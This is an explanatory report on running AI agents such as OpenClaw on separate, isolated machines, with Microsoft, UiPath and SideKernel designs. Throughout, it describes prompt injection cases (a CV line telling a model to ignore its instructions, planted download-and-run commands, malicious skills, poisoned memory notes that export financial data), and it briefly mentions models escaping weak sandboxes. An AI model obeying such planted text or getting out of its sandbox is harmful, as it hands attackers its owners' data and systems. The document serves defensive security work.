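# Separate, isolated machines for AI agents: keeping a compromised agent out of the company network

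## How an intruder spreads from one machine, and what a separate host changes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step of a task and carries it out by running commands, calling other software or sending messages. The agent host is the physical or virtual machine on which the agent runs its commands. It may be a developer's laptop, a server that also does other work, or a dedicated host, which is a machine that the company uses only to run agents and that holds no employee's files or accounts. The case for a dedicated host is that outsiders can take control of agents, and whoever controls one machine on an ordinary company network has many ways to reach others.

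The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, counts the tools, outside data sources, memory and planning software around a model as parts of the agent. It notes that each part gives an attacker another place to start. The agencies recommend isolating agents where possible and, for now, using them only for low-risk work that involves nothing sensitive.

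### How an outsider takes over an agent

The best-known method is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example. A recruiter's program asks a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as a single run of text, and may follow instructions in either.

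David C's title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop that attack almost completely by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no such separation. They predict the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection, and advises designers to limit what a system can do if an attack succeeds.

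*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later models do better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers with 15 tries got through to Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases on one test, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, and in none of 129 browser scenarios. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found a much higher average success rate of 19.6%, but it tested undefended models, including old and small ones such as GPT-4o-mini. The tests differ too much for their figures to be compared directly. Most of the rates are above zero, though, and even a low rate can be enough for an attacker who can send a thousand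 emails.

The consequences of a successful injection depend on what the agent can do. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave an agent a command line on a simulated user's computer and planted an instruction to download and run a program from an untrusted address. An agent that obeys lets the attacker run any code on that computer, which is the starting point of a conventional cyberattack. The model's good behaviour then no longer matters, because the attacker's program runs without the model's cooperation.

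A malicious add-on is a more direct route. Agents load extra tools, some from public registries where anyone can publish, and Microsoft compares adding one to installing privileged code. An attacker can also bypass the agent's software and steal the credentials it uses to prove its identity, such as passwords, keys or tokens. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers obtain credentials when organisations never change them, share one among several agents or protect them badly. Poor credential handling seems widespread. The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026) cites the security company Token Security's finding that 51% of agentic chatbots' external actions rely on hard-coded credentials, which are written into the program or its settings. Token Security has a commercial interest in the problem, so the exact number should be treated with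 some caution.

In all these cases the intruder starts as an insider, because the agent's machine is already behind the company's firewall and the agent already has accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates this with a hypothetical purchasing agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then do everything the agent may do, including changing contracts and approving payments. The attacker's actions appear in the logs as those of a trusted agent, which delays discovery. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its high privileges on behalf of someone who has none.

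Such an intruder may not need much skill. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a guide to an agent that people run on their own machines, describes how penetration testers took over an agent and told it in ordinary language to query an internal database. The agent connected and exported the sensitive tables.

### Three routes onward

Lateral movement is an intruder's spread from the first compromised machine or account to others. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists nine techniques for it. Most of them rely on a network connection, a credential or a shared service.

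An intruder can spread over the network when the compromised machine can connect to another machine and a program listening there has a flaw. A company can close this route by either fixing the flaw or blocking the connection.

An intruder who has a credential can log in as its owner without exploiting a flaw. Computers in regular use store many kinds of credentials, including saved passwords, keys for remote login, tokens for cloud services, and the cookies that keep a browser signed in. A stolen cookie can get past some forms of two-step login because the owner has already completed both steps. MITRE notes that using legitimate credentials and the system's own tools may also be stealthier than bringing in new software.

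A shared service is a system that machines in different parts of the company can all use, such as a cache or a package store, which holds ready-made software components for programmers to download. The intruder leaves a doctored file on the service, and another machine later fetches and runs it. The two machines never connect to each other, so a rule against direct connections doesn't stop this. MITRE's examples include network drives and internal code repositories. It also lists the tools administrators use to install software across a company, which are worse because they are designed to run commands on many machines at once.

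An intruder often combines these routes. They may cross a network connection to a server, find a credential there, and use it to access a shared service that the first machine could not reach.

### The company as a graph

Because moves combine in this way, a list of an agent's permissions is a poor guide to how far an intruder would get. Security researchers instead draw a graph in which each machine and account is a node. An arrow runs from node A to node B if someone in control of A could take control of B in one move, by any of the three routes. There may be no arrow back from B to A. For example, an administrator's laptop can usually log in to a web server, but the server cannot log in to the laptop.

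Real graphs of this sort are large. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which treats lateral movement as finding routes through a graph, describes a standard research dataset from the Los Alamos National Laboratory. The dataset covers 58 days of activity on a working network, with 12,425 users, 17,684 machines and about 1.65 billion recorded events. *SENTINEL-RL* argues that on a network of that size, choosing sensibly which machine to quarantine requires analysing the pattern of logins around the compromised one.

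The blast radius of a machine or account is everything an intruder can reach or change after taking it over. On the graph this has an exact meaning. If *a* is the agent's node, then

B(a) = the set of all nodes *v* such that a path of arrows leads from *a* to *v*.

Suppose the agent host can connect to a build server, the build server stores the key of a deployment account, and that account can change the customer database. The database is then in the agent's blast radius, three moves away, although nobody gave the agent permission to access it.

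Some writers define the term more narrowly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, cites work that counts the resources a party can access in a graph of permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds a budget. Each resource *r* gets a damage score, blast(r), between 0 and 1, and each agent has a ceiling, which its actions gradually use up. A resource belongs to the agent's maximal blast radius if it lies within the agent's assigned scope and its score still fits into what remains of the budget:

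BR_max = (resources in scope) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling − budget used so far}.

The paper then proves that when one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's blast radius is always contained in the first one's. Delegation may reduce the scope and the remaining budget but never increase either, so the set that satisfies both conditions cannot grow. An attacker who takes over a helper agent far down the chain can therefore do no more damage than the helper's position allows.

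This guarantee is useful for authorised actions, but it does not cover a password left in a file or a flaw in a reachable server. The Hacker News article makes the same objection to permission lists, because they record what an identity can access directly but omit the routes an agent could piece together from whatever it finds. The wider definition, which includes those routes, is the right one for judging where to put an agent.

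Even the wider graph may lack some arrows. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a fleet of agents in which compromise spreads along technical links (shared credentials, a shared tool, a machine within reach). It adds a second layer for agents that can put text in front of one another. On that layer, a compromised agent makes a request with a plausible pretext, and the other agent carries it out using its own legitimate permissions. Those arrows remain when an agent has its own machine but still exchanges messages with other agents.

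An intruder on a dedicated host has few routes to other machines. Connection rules remove the network routes, and keeping employees' files, keys and browser sessions off the host removes most of the routes that depend on stolen credentials. A dedicated host doesn't change anything in the rest of the company or make the agent harder to fool.

### A worked example

The invented company in this example has 200 machines on a flat network, where any machine may open a connection to any other. One of the machines runs an agent. This kind of network is plausible. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes that small and medium-sized firms often keep all their computers on one or two local networks, and that the machines often accept the same administrator's credentials.

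An intruder takes over the agent and tries the other 199 machines. Suppose that each of them falls with probability 0.02, independently of the rest. The chance that none falls is 0.98^199, or about 0.018. The chance that at least one falls is

1 − 0.98^199 ≈ 0.98,

or about 98%. On average the intruder gains four machines.

Now the company moves the agent to a dedicated host that may connect to two services and to nothing else. Each service is as fragile as before. The chance that at least one falls is

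1 − 0.98^2 ≈ 0.04,

or about 4%. To get the same result on the flat network by repairing machines, the company would have to bring each machine's chance of falling down from 2% to about 0.02%, a hundredfold improvement on 199 computers. Restricting one host's connections is a good deal easier.

This arithmetic assumes that each machine falls independently of the others, so it understates the chance of the outcome companies fear most, the loss of every machine. Machines in one company tend to run the same software, miss the same updates and accept the same administrator's password. In the extreme case, all 199 are identical, and whatever works on one works on all. Then either all of them fall, with probability 0.02, or none does. The average loss is still about four machines, and the chance of losing at least one on the flat network drops from 98% to 2%. But that 2% is now the chance of losing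 all of them, which the independent model puts at practically zero.

In the extreme case, the chance that the intruder spreads is 2% with or without the dedicated host, but the host reduces the loss from 199 machines to two services. Real companies lie somewhere between the two versions, so a defender should expect separation to reduce both the likelihood of spread and its extent, though the simple formula cannot give the proportions. Shared credentials bring a company closer to the extreme case. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports that in a contained test network of 33 machines, an accidental leak of administrator credentials to the attacking agents sharply accelerated their spread.

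The example also covers only the intruder's first move. If the intruder takes over one of the two permitted services, and that service sits on the old flat network, the intruder has about a 98% chance of spreading again from there. All 200 machines are still in the agent's blast radius as defined above, although the intruder can now reach them only through the two services. To cut that path, a company also has to restrict those services.

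### One credential added

Suppose next that the agent needs to read documents from a cloud storage service, and someone puts a token for that service on the dedicated host. Anyone on the internet can reach the service's login page, and only the token keeps strangers out.

The connection rule only restricts which machines the agent host may contact, so it doesn't stop an intruder who has copied the token from using it on their own computer to reach the storage service. That traffic goes directly to the cloud provider and never crosses the company's network. If storage is one of the two permitted services, the intruder can use the token from the agent host without copying it out, because the rule allows that connection.

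Suppose the intruder has a 50% chance of being able to use the token, independently of everything else. The chance of getting beyond the agent host then rises from 4% to 1 − (0.98^2 × 0.5), or about 52%. The network rule still works, but it protects against the smaller part of the risk.

Tighter egress control, which limits the outside addresses a machine may contact, makes it harder to copy the token off the machine, but it doesn't help when the agent has to contact the storage service anyway. The company can better protect the store by issuing a token that opens only one folder, expires within an hour, or works only from the company's addresses. It can also keep the token off the agent host and give it to a proxy, a separate program that makes requests for the agent.

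A shared service opens a similar gap. One of the two permitted services might be a package store from which the company's programmers also fetch components. If the agent's account can write to that store, an intruder who controls the agent could plant malicious code there and reach any programmer's machine that fetches and runs it. An auditor who checked only the connection rules would miss this path, because the agent connects only to permitted services.

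### Segmentation and zero trust

Security engineers were working on this problem well before AI agents. The traditional design puts a firewall between a company and the internet and largely trusts whatever is inside. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that once attackers are through the perimeter, nothing hinders their lateral movement. It compares this to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everybody in the boarding area is then trusted. The remedy is to make these trusted areas as small as possible and move the checkpoints close to the things they protect.

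Segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only listed connections between them. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), contrasts two data centres. In one, all the servers share a zone, and any compromised computer in the organisation can potentially reach them all. In the other, each server can communicate only with the servers it needs for its job. The dedicated host in the worked example applies the second design to a single machine.

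Zero trust goes further by removing network location as a reason to trust anyone. Each request for a resource must pass a check of who is asking, from what device, and whether they need the resource. A group called the Jericho Forum publicised the idea in 2004, before John Kindervag coined the term at the research firm Forrester.

The cloud token in the example needs this approach. NIST observes that a perimeter firewall cannot protect cloud services outside the perimeter, whereas a check at the service itself can take the circumstances of a request into account. In CISA's example, a user connecting from a known company device during working hours gets different access than when connecting from an unknown device abroad at night. Such a check would probably stop an intruder who tried the stolen token from home. It would do much less against one who stayed on the agent host, where the device,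 address and hour are all as expected, so zero trust complements the narrow token but does not replace it.

### The ladder of separation

Rules about files and connections need something to enforce them. The usual choices differ in how much the agent's code shares with everything else the company runs. From the least separation to the most:

1. A process sandbox runs the agent as a program on a shared machine, where the operating system refuses it certain files, commands or connections.
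2. A container is an isolated group of processes with its own view of files and network, though it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system.
3. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with a kernel of its own, which a program called a hypervisor keeps apart from the host.
4. A physical machine shares no processor, memory or disk with other work.
5. A separate network takes away the machine's connections to the rest of the company, or all but a few listed ones.

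Companies can mix these. CISA's guidance describes enforcing connection rules on network equipment and the machine itself, and in container platforms, hypervisors and cloud services, so an agent in a container can have stricter network limits than one on a physical machine.

A higher rung makes it harder to break out of the agent host, but it does not reduce what an intruder can do with the agent's own credentials. If the intruder can't escape it, a container that holds no credentials and may contact only one harmless service has a smaller blast radius than a physical machine in a locked room with an administrator's token on its disk. Even the top rung can be breached, because people carry files on USB sticks to machines that have no network connection. MITRE lists removable media among the techniques of lateral movement for this reason.

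## OpenClaw and Microsoft's advice to give it its own machine

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that lets a language model operate a computer as a personal assistant. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. The owner sends it requests through WhatsApp, Slack or another chat service, and it browses the web, edits files, runs scripts and sends messages. It also works on a schedule. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* describes an agent that checks the owner's inbox each morning, flags anything urgent and continues longer tasks while the owner is away. By April 2026 the project had 363,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* notes that this is more than React, a widely used web library, gathered in a decade.

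People ran OpenClaw on work computers because their mail, documents and open accounts were already there, and because installing it took one command. VentureBeat reports that the security company Bitdefender found employees installing it on corporate machines and connecting it to Slack, Gmail and SharePoint. At the automation company UiPath, some staff asked the security team for permission to try it, and the team suspected that others would install it without asking.

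OpenClaw runs with the permissions of whoever installs it, so on a work laptop it can open every file that the employee can. *The trust boundary*, in OpenClaw's documentation, explains that the sandbox is off by default and that commands run on the host without asking for approval, because the maintainers built the software for one trusted user. *Case Study* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), cites a public database that listed over 400 OpenClaw vulnerabilities by late April 2026, more than ten of them critical, though newer versions had fixed many. It also reports that the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious "skills" on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Skills are add-ons that users download from a public registry called ClawHub.

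### Microsoft's position

In February 2026 Microsoft's Defender security researchers advised companies to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials". The agent installs skills and acts on text written by strangers, and its tokens stay on the machine between tasks, where an intruder can find them. The researchers considered OpenClaw unsuitable for an ordinary personal or corporate workstation. They advised companies that need to evaluate it to use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical device, with accounts created for the agent and no sensitive data.

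Their reasoning starts from the assumption that an agent which reads outside content and installs extensions will eventually take in something malicious. They illustrate this with a compromise in five steps:

1. **Distribution.** An attacker publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub and promotes it, or waits for people to find it.
2. **Installation.** A developer installs the skill because it looks useful. In a permissive setup the agent may install it without anyone's approval.
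3. **State access.** The attacker gets at the tokens, settings and transcripts that the agent stores, and at the files that hold its standing instructions.
4. **Privilege reuse.** With the tokens, the attacker works through the normal interfaces of the connected services, and the activity resembles legitimate automation.
5. **Persistence.** The attacker changes the configuration so that access lasts, for example by adding a scheduled task or by approving a new app's access to an account.

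Instead of using a skill, the attacker can post instructions to a feed that many agents read, such as Moltbook, a social network for agents. One post can reach all of them.

Microsoft lists five baseline guardrails separately from this chain. The table matches each one to the step it interrupts.

| Guardrail | Step interrupted | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent only in isolation | State access | The attacker finds the agent's files, but none of an employee's documents, keys or browser sessions |
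| Use dedicated credentials and non-sensitive data | Privilege reuse | Stolen tokens open only the agent's accounts, and regular replacement shortens their life |
| Monitor the agent's saved instructions and memory | Persistence | Reviewers can notice new standing rules or newly trusted sources |
| Back up the agent's state | None directly | The company can rebuild quickly |
| Rebuild regularly, and at once after odd behaviour | Persistence | Wiping the machine removes altered tasks and settings |

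None of the five baseline measures prevents malicious skills from being distributed or installed. Microsoft covers installation in a longer list of controls, where it recommends restricting the sources of skills and fixing the versions of approved ones. The baseline limits what malicious code can do once it is running, which fits the researchers' assumption that prevention will fail at some point.

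### Rebuilding, and what it leaves behind

Companies usually rebuild a machine after an incident. Microsoft recommends also rebuilding it on a schedule, because an intruder may leave only a changed setting and no malware for a scanner to find.

IMDA gives an example of how subtle such a change can be. An attacker gets two notes into the agent's long-term memory at different times. One is an instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and the other is an instruction to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks reasonable on its own, but an agent that follows both sends the company's financial data to the attacker. Both notes stay in memory when the agent is restarted.

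A rebuild can also leave planted instructions in place if the company restores the agent's memory from a backup made after the attack. Microsoft suggests backing up the agent's working folder, which excludes its credentials, but that folder may still contain the instructions. Someone therefore has to read the saved memory before restoring it, or start the agent with an empty memory.

Wiping the machine also doesn't undo changes the attacker made elsewhere. If the attacker gave a new app access to the agent's cloud account, the cloud provider still has that approval on record after the wipe. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) therefore extends recovery to the agent's memory and the services it uses. In practice, this means revoking tokens and checking app approvals on the same day as the rebuild.

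### Placing the machine on the network

On a flat office network, a separate computer can still try to connect to every other machine. The five guardrails do not cover this, but Microsoft's longer list recommends limiting the agent host's outbound connections to known destinations that the business needs.

The simplest improvement is a guest network, which lets visitors reach the internet but not internal machines. DefectDojo's *Using OpenClaw Without Getting Hacked* suggests one for a physically separate machine such as a Mac Mini. A guest network usually allows connections to the whole internet, however, so an intruder can still send stolen data anywhere.

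A separate zone lets the company control both. Administrators normally start with default deny, where the firewall refuses every connection in either direction unless a rule allows it. They then allow the few connections the agent needs, perhaps to the model provider, the chat service and a proxy for web pages. IMDA prefers a proxy to a plain list of allowed addresses, because a proxy can inspect requests, limit their rate and record them.

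The rules should also depend on which machine opens a connection. Administrators need to reach the agent host to maintain it, but the host doesn't need to start connections to their laptops. A firewall can enforce this by recording each connection an administrator opens and letting the replies through, while blocking any new connection from the host to the laptop. The company's graph then has an arrow from the laptop to the host but none back.

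Omar Shahine, the Microsoft vice president in charge of its OpenClaw work, describes such an arrangement in a personal *Security Hardening Guide*. Shahine's own devices may connect to one another and to the agent's machine. No rule lists the agent's machine as a source, so it cannot open a connection to any of those devices. To check this, Shahine tries a real connection from the agent's machine to the laptop, which should fail, and then one in the other direction, which should succeed. The networking software's ordinary ping does not work for this test because it checks whether two machines can set up an encrypted path, which can succeed even when the rules block all real traffic.

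These tests matter because written rules do not always take effect. IMDA warns that container platforms may ignore a network policy because of an underlying setting. OpenClaw's maintainers say, for example, that Docker, the most common container software, passes traffic for its published ports through its own forwarding rules. A server's firewall may therefore look closed to an administrator while a container behind it accepts connections.

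Restricting which machine can open a connection does not restrict what comes back over it. An administrator who opens a web page hosted on the agent's machine loads whatever an intruder has put on that page. OpenClaw can display pages made by the agent, and its maintainers recommend treating those pages like any other untrusted website.

The firewall also has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it. An intruder with administrator rights on the agent's host could switch off a firewall running there, so the rules belong on a network device or in the cloud provider's settings. OpenClaw's browser tool refuses private network addresses by default, but OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* acknowledges that some redirects, pop-ups and background requests can get past the check, and recommends external egress control or a proxy for complete prevention.

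### How convenience reconnects the machine

A host that starts out well isolated can lose that isolation later, when somebody connects it to something useful. The firewall may not block these connections, because many of them look like permitted internet traffic.

A mesh VPN, for example, joins a person's devices into a private network through encrypted tunnels, wherever the devices are. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend one called Tailscale for remote access, which is sensible because the alternative is often to expose the agent's control page to the internet. But if the agent host and an employee's laptop both join, and the VPN lets all members contact one another, the tunnel bypasses the office firewall. One-way rules like Shahine's restore the separation inside the VPN.

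OpenClaw also has a pairing feature that lets the agent run commands on a second computer. The maintainers say that pairing a Mac allows remote code execution on it. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* places the agent's control program and every paired device in a single trust domain. Pairing an agent on a dedicated host with the employee's laptop therefore undoes most of the benefit of isolating the agent.

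A synced folder is another shared service. Because it copies files both ways, an intruder on the agent host can read the employee's documents and plant doctored ones. Virtual machines and containers have the same weakness when they have access to folders on the computer that runs them. A shared folder is safer if it holds only copies and employees never open files from it.

If an employee signs in to a synced browser profile on the agent host, the browser may download all the passwords saved on the employee's other computers, even if no one intended it. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend a profile used only by the agent, with syncing and password managers turned off. A separate Chrome extension connects the agent to the browser on a person's own computer. For new pairings, the extension's recommended setting gives the agent access to nearly all ordinary tabs in the person's browser profile,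 including any in which the person is logged in to mail or a bank.

Of all the ways to reconnect an isolated agent to the company, a company login probably restores the most access at once. Many companies use a single login for mail, documents and internal applications. If the agent's machine is signed in with an employee's account, an intruder who compromises it can use all of these over the internet. OpenClaw's *Secrets and storage* warns that mixing personal and company identities on one host "collapses the separation". According to GeekWire, Shahine's team at Microsoft designs its agents with their own identities and mailboxes. Administrators can then restrict or disable an agent's account without affecting the employee's.

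### UiPath's virtual machine

UiPath's *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments* describes how the company applied similar advice. Its security team wanted to separate the agent from users' data and record its actions, without making it much harder to set up than the standard version. The team built a virtual machine that an employee can create with one command and destroy with another.

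OpenClaw runs inside it under a restricted account that can write to only a few folders and cannot see users' home directories. The team turned off plugins, messages between agents and every chat channel except the web page, but left the browser on because employees need current information. The team also waits a few days before installing OpenClaw updates, hoping that other users will discover a compromised release first.

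The machine continuously sends its logs to Microsoft's Azure cloud. When the machine starts, the employee logs in to Azure, and the machine obtains a token that can only write to that employee's log store. The machine then logs out of Azure so that no general cloud credential remains on it. The token lasts at most seven days. Shortly before it expires, a small program in front of the agent blocks access until the employee renews the token, so the employee cannot keep using the agent after logging has lapsed.

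UiPath is open about the gaps. To run the agent's tools in containers, the team gave OpenClaw's process a permission that an intruder could easily turn into full control of the virtual machine. The team accepted this risk because the virtual machine is the outer boundary. Network monitoring is still on its list of improvements, and the design doesn't limit where the machine may connect. The lack of connection limits is probably the more important gap, because the virtual machine runs on the employee's own computer and such machines normally reach the network through their host. Unless the company adds rules, an intruder in the virtual machine could try to reach the same internal servers as the employee's computer.

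### What a separate machine costs

VentureBeat estimates that a rented environment costs about $7 to $10 a month, compared with $599 for a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer that many OpenClaw setup guides recommend. The Mac costs as much as five to seven years of rent. The rented version uses a temporary microVM from Cloudflare, which VentureBeat estimates takes an afternoon to set up. Neither price includes the fees for the language model.

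The two options also differ in what an intruder can reach. TechRadar rates the isolation of a Mac Mini or similar device as medium and that of a rented server as very high. A rented server starts outside the company's network, whereas a new computer in the office starts inside it. Putting the Mac in its own network zone would remove much of that difference. However, a mistake in the rented server's settings can expose the agent to anyone on the internet. VentureBeat reports that the internet-scanning company Censys saw the number of publicly reachable OpenClaw installations rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week.

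For a company, the machine is probably the cheapest part of this setup. Somebody also has to maintain the firewall rules, create the agent's accounts, read its logs and rebuild the machine, and none of the published prices covers that work.

### How the official advice compares

Official bodies in several countries agree that OpenClaw should not run on an everyday work computer, but they differ on what counts as separate enough. In March 2026, China's national computer emergency response centre and the Cyber Security Association of China advised ordinary users to use a dedicated device, a virtual machine or a container, as CGTN (2026) reported. OpenClaw's maintainers offer companies the same three choices for an agent shared by a team. Microsoft names only a virtual machine or a physical device. IMDA recommends a dedicated device or a separate cloud instance and warns that basic containers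 or virtual machines may not be enough on their own, although the reason it gives, a shared kernel, applies only to containers.

The two Singapore agencies give the most detailed advice on the surrounding controls. Both recommend a proxy for outbound traffic, short-lived credentials from a separate service, and tests in which staff attempt forbidden actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write about agents in general, so their advice to isolate agents is less specific.

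OpenClaw's maintainers focus more on who can message the agent. They assume that everyone with access to an installation trusts each other, and they recommend separate installations, preferably on separate machines, for people who don't. They also don't count a prompt injection as a vulnerability in OpenClaw unless it gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. That is a defensible rule for sorting bug reports, but it leaves the company running OpenClaw responsible for containing a compromised agent.

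This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the sources are not all independent. IMDA lists Microsoft's post and the Chinese guidance among its references, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore took its recommendations from IMDA. The advice is well reasoned, but none of these bodies reports an experiment in which a separate machine stopped an intruder from spreading.

### Whether a separated agent is still useful

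The main objection to this advice is that people want OpenClaw because it can use their mail and files. IMDA accepts an inherent trade-off, because a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful. Shahine wants an agent that sorts a person's inbox during meetings and prepares their day before they wake up. An agent can't do either of these things if it has only an empty mailbox and an invented calendar.

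The objection is weaker for other work. An agent can research public websites or test code from one repository without access to anyone's email. A company that wants only this loses very little by giving the agent a separate machine.

The usual answer is that a company can add any further access one item at a time. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend starting with the smallest access that works and widening it as confidence grows. VentureBeat proposes using throwaway accounts and a calendar of fake appointments for the first month. UiPath prefers read-only access, which it considers productive enough for most purposes, and recommends a separate account if the agent must send messages.

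This works well when the items are small. Shahine's agent needed to back up its files to one GitHub repository, but the login already on the machine could open all of Shahine's repositories. Shahine gave the agent a key that works only for that repository and removed the general GitHub tools from its list of approved commands. The agent can still back up its files, but an intruder who steals the key can reach only that repository. Shahine warns that approving a whole folder of scripts would restore the wider access, since any script in it could call the general tools.

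Giving the agent access to a mailbox adds much more risk. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", describes a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Read-only access to an employee's inbox supplies the first two, because the inbox holds private data and anyone can send the employee an email. The agent usually has the third already. A cautious company that grants only read access to mail may therefore still take on most of the risk.

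The company can instead give the agent its own address and have employees forward the messages they want it to handle. An intruder then sees only the forwarded messages, not ten years of correspondence. But the agent can no longer do the unattended sorting that Shahine describes, so the objection still holds for the most ambitious uses.

A trial month reveals the agent's ordinary mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about attacks, because real attackers have little reason to target an account with nothing in it. VentureBeat suggests that testers plant hostile instructions themselves, which makes a trial without incidents more informative. Permissions also tend to accumulate after the trial, so a company that adds them one at a time should review them and remove those it no longer needs.

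A company could instead give an agent broad access and have a person approve each action, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this safeguard. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests, and they paid less attention as the requests multiplied. Anthropic argues that people give up more by refusing to use agents as agents take on more work, so developers should use the agent's environment to limit the damage it can do. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from that conclusion, but the 93% figure is easier to believe because it counts against a safeguard in the company's own product.

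Microsoft's February guidance on OpenClaw is more cautious. It says that for most environments the right decision "may be not to deploy it", and advises organisations that go ahead anyway to use a separate machine. Yet by 1 May 2026, while that guidance still stood, more than 3,000 Microsoft employees a day were testing an assistant from Shahine's OpenClaw team, according to GeekWire. In June the company launched Microsoft Scout, an assistant for businesses that contains OpenClaw code and works with mail, calendars and files.

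These positions can be reconciled because the February advice concerned OpenClaw as people download it, with its credentials stored beside it. In Scout, Microsoft treats the agent's container as untrusted and keeps the identity, tokens and policy outside it. Jakob Werner, one of the developers, said the team had to contain the agent without restricting "the possibilities down to nothing". Microsoft has published the design but no results from attacks on it, and it launched Scout only as an experimental release. A company that runs the ordinary version of OpenClaw lacks these protections unless it builds them itself, so the February advice still applies.

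## A virtual machine for each session: SideKernel and Amazon's AgentCore

Official advice on OpenClaw differs on whether a container isolates an agent well enough from the host computer. The disagreement is mostly about the kernel, which every container shares with its host.

The kernel limits which files and processes each container can see and refuses requests for anything else. An intruder in a container can still send the kernel many kinds of request, and a flaw in how it handles any one of them may give the intruder control of the host and every other container. A careless setting, such as one that gives the container access to the host's own files, can have the same effect.

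A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an intruder who takes over that kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, the intruder needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the virtual machine monitor, the program that supplies the simulated disk, network card and other devices. The hypervisor and monitor give an intruder much less to attack than a full kernel does. A microVM simulates a simpler machine, which leaves even less to attack and lets it start quickly.

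Prasakis (2026) argues for microVMs on these grounds in *SideKernel* and notes that Amazon already uses them to run its cloud customers' code, but the paper doesn't rank every alternative. Seatbelt, a sandbox built into macOS, shares the host's kernel, which enforces a policy on each program. Prasakis thinks a fair comparison would depend on which attacks are being considered. Capable models have sometimes escaped weakly configured sandboxes, so the settings matter as well as the type of boundary.

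### A SideKernel session on a Mac

Dimitrios Prasakis of the Georgia Institute of Technology built SideKernel for people who run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on their own Macs. The developer opens a project folder in the terminal and types one command. SideKernel then starts a new microVM with a small Linux kernel, an Ubuntu file system and Claude Code already installed.

SideKernel mounts the project folder in the microVM, so the agent can read, change or delete any file in that folder. Before the microVM starts, SideKernel copies in the skills, plugins and helper agents the developer has set up for Claude Code on the Mac. The agent can get other files from the Mac only if the developer approves a request for them. Prasakis accepts the risk to the project folder because Claude Code has the same access when it runs without a sandbox, and developers expect it to have that access.

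An intruder in the microVM can also reach the Mac through the folder, without exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor. If the intruder alters one of the project's build scripts and the developer later runs it directly on the Mac, the script runs with the developer's permissions. A developer can avoid this by running the project's code only inside the microVM, or by reading the agent's changes before running anything outside it.

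The agent's login is better protected. A small proxy on the Mac adds the Claude credentials to the agent's requests, so they never stay in the microVM. If the developer logs in from inside the microVM, SideKernel copies the credentials to the Mac's password store and deletes them from the microVM.

The microVM uses the Mac's internet connection. One command cuts off all outbound traffic except to Anthropic's servers, which the agent needs to work, and the developer must approve turning the rest back on. SideKernel has no setting in between, such as a list of permitted sites, and it keeps no record of the addresses the agent contacts. When a program in the microVM starts a web server, SideKernel automatically makes it available to programs on the Mac. This is convenient for testing a website, but Prasakis lists it as a risk because a malicious agent could offer a harmful service there.

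When the session ends, SideKernel discards the microVM, but changes to the project folder remain. Installed packages and settings also remain if someone has typed `save` inside the microVM, which stores them in a personal image that later sessions start from. The developer then doesn't have to reinstall tools every time, but a malicious package saved during one project will still be there for the next. Prasakis describes approval steps for fetching files and restoring the network, but none for saving, so a compromised agent might be able to save its own changes. A careful developer would rebuild the image from time to time.

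### What SideKernel's tests measured

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes for the Mac on 23 tests. A sandbox passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do a particular task, such as copying in a file or keeping installed packages after a restart.

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
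| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

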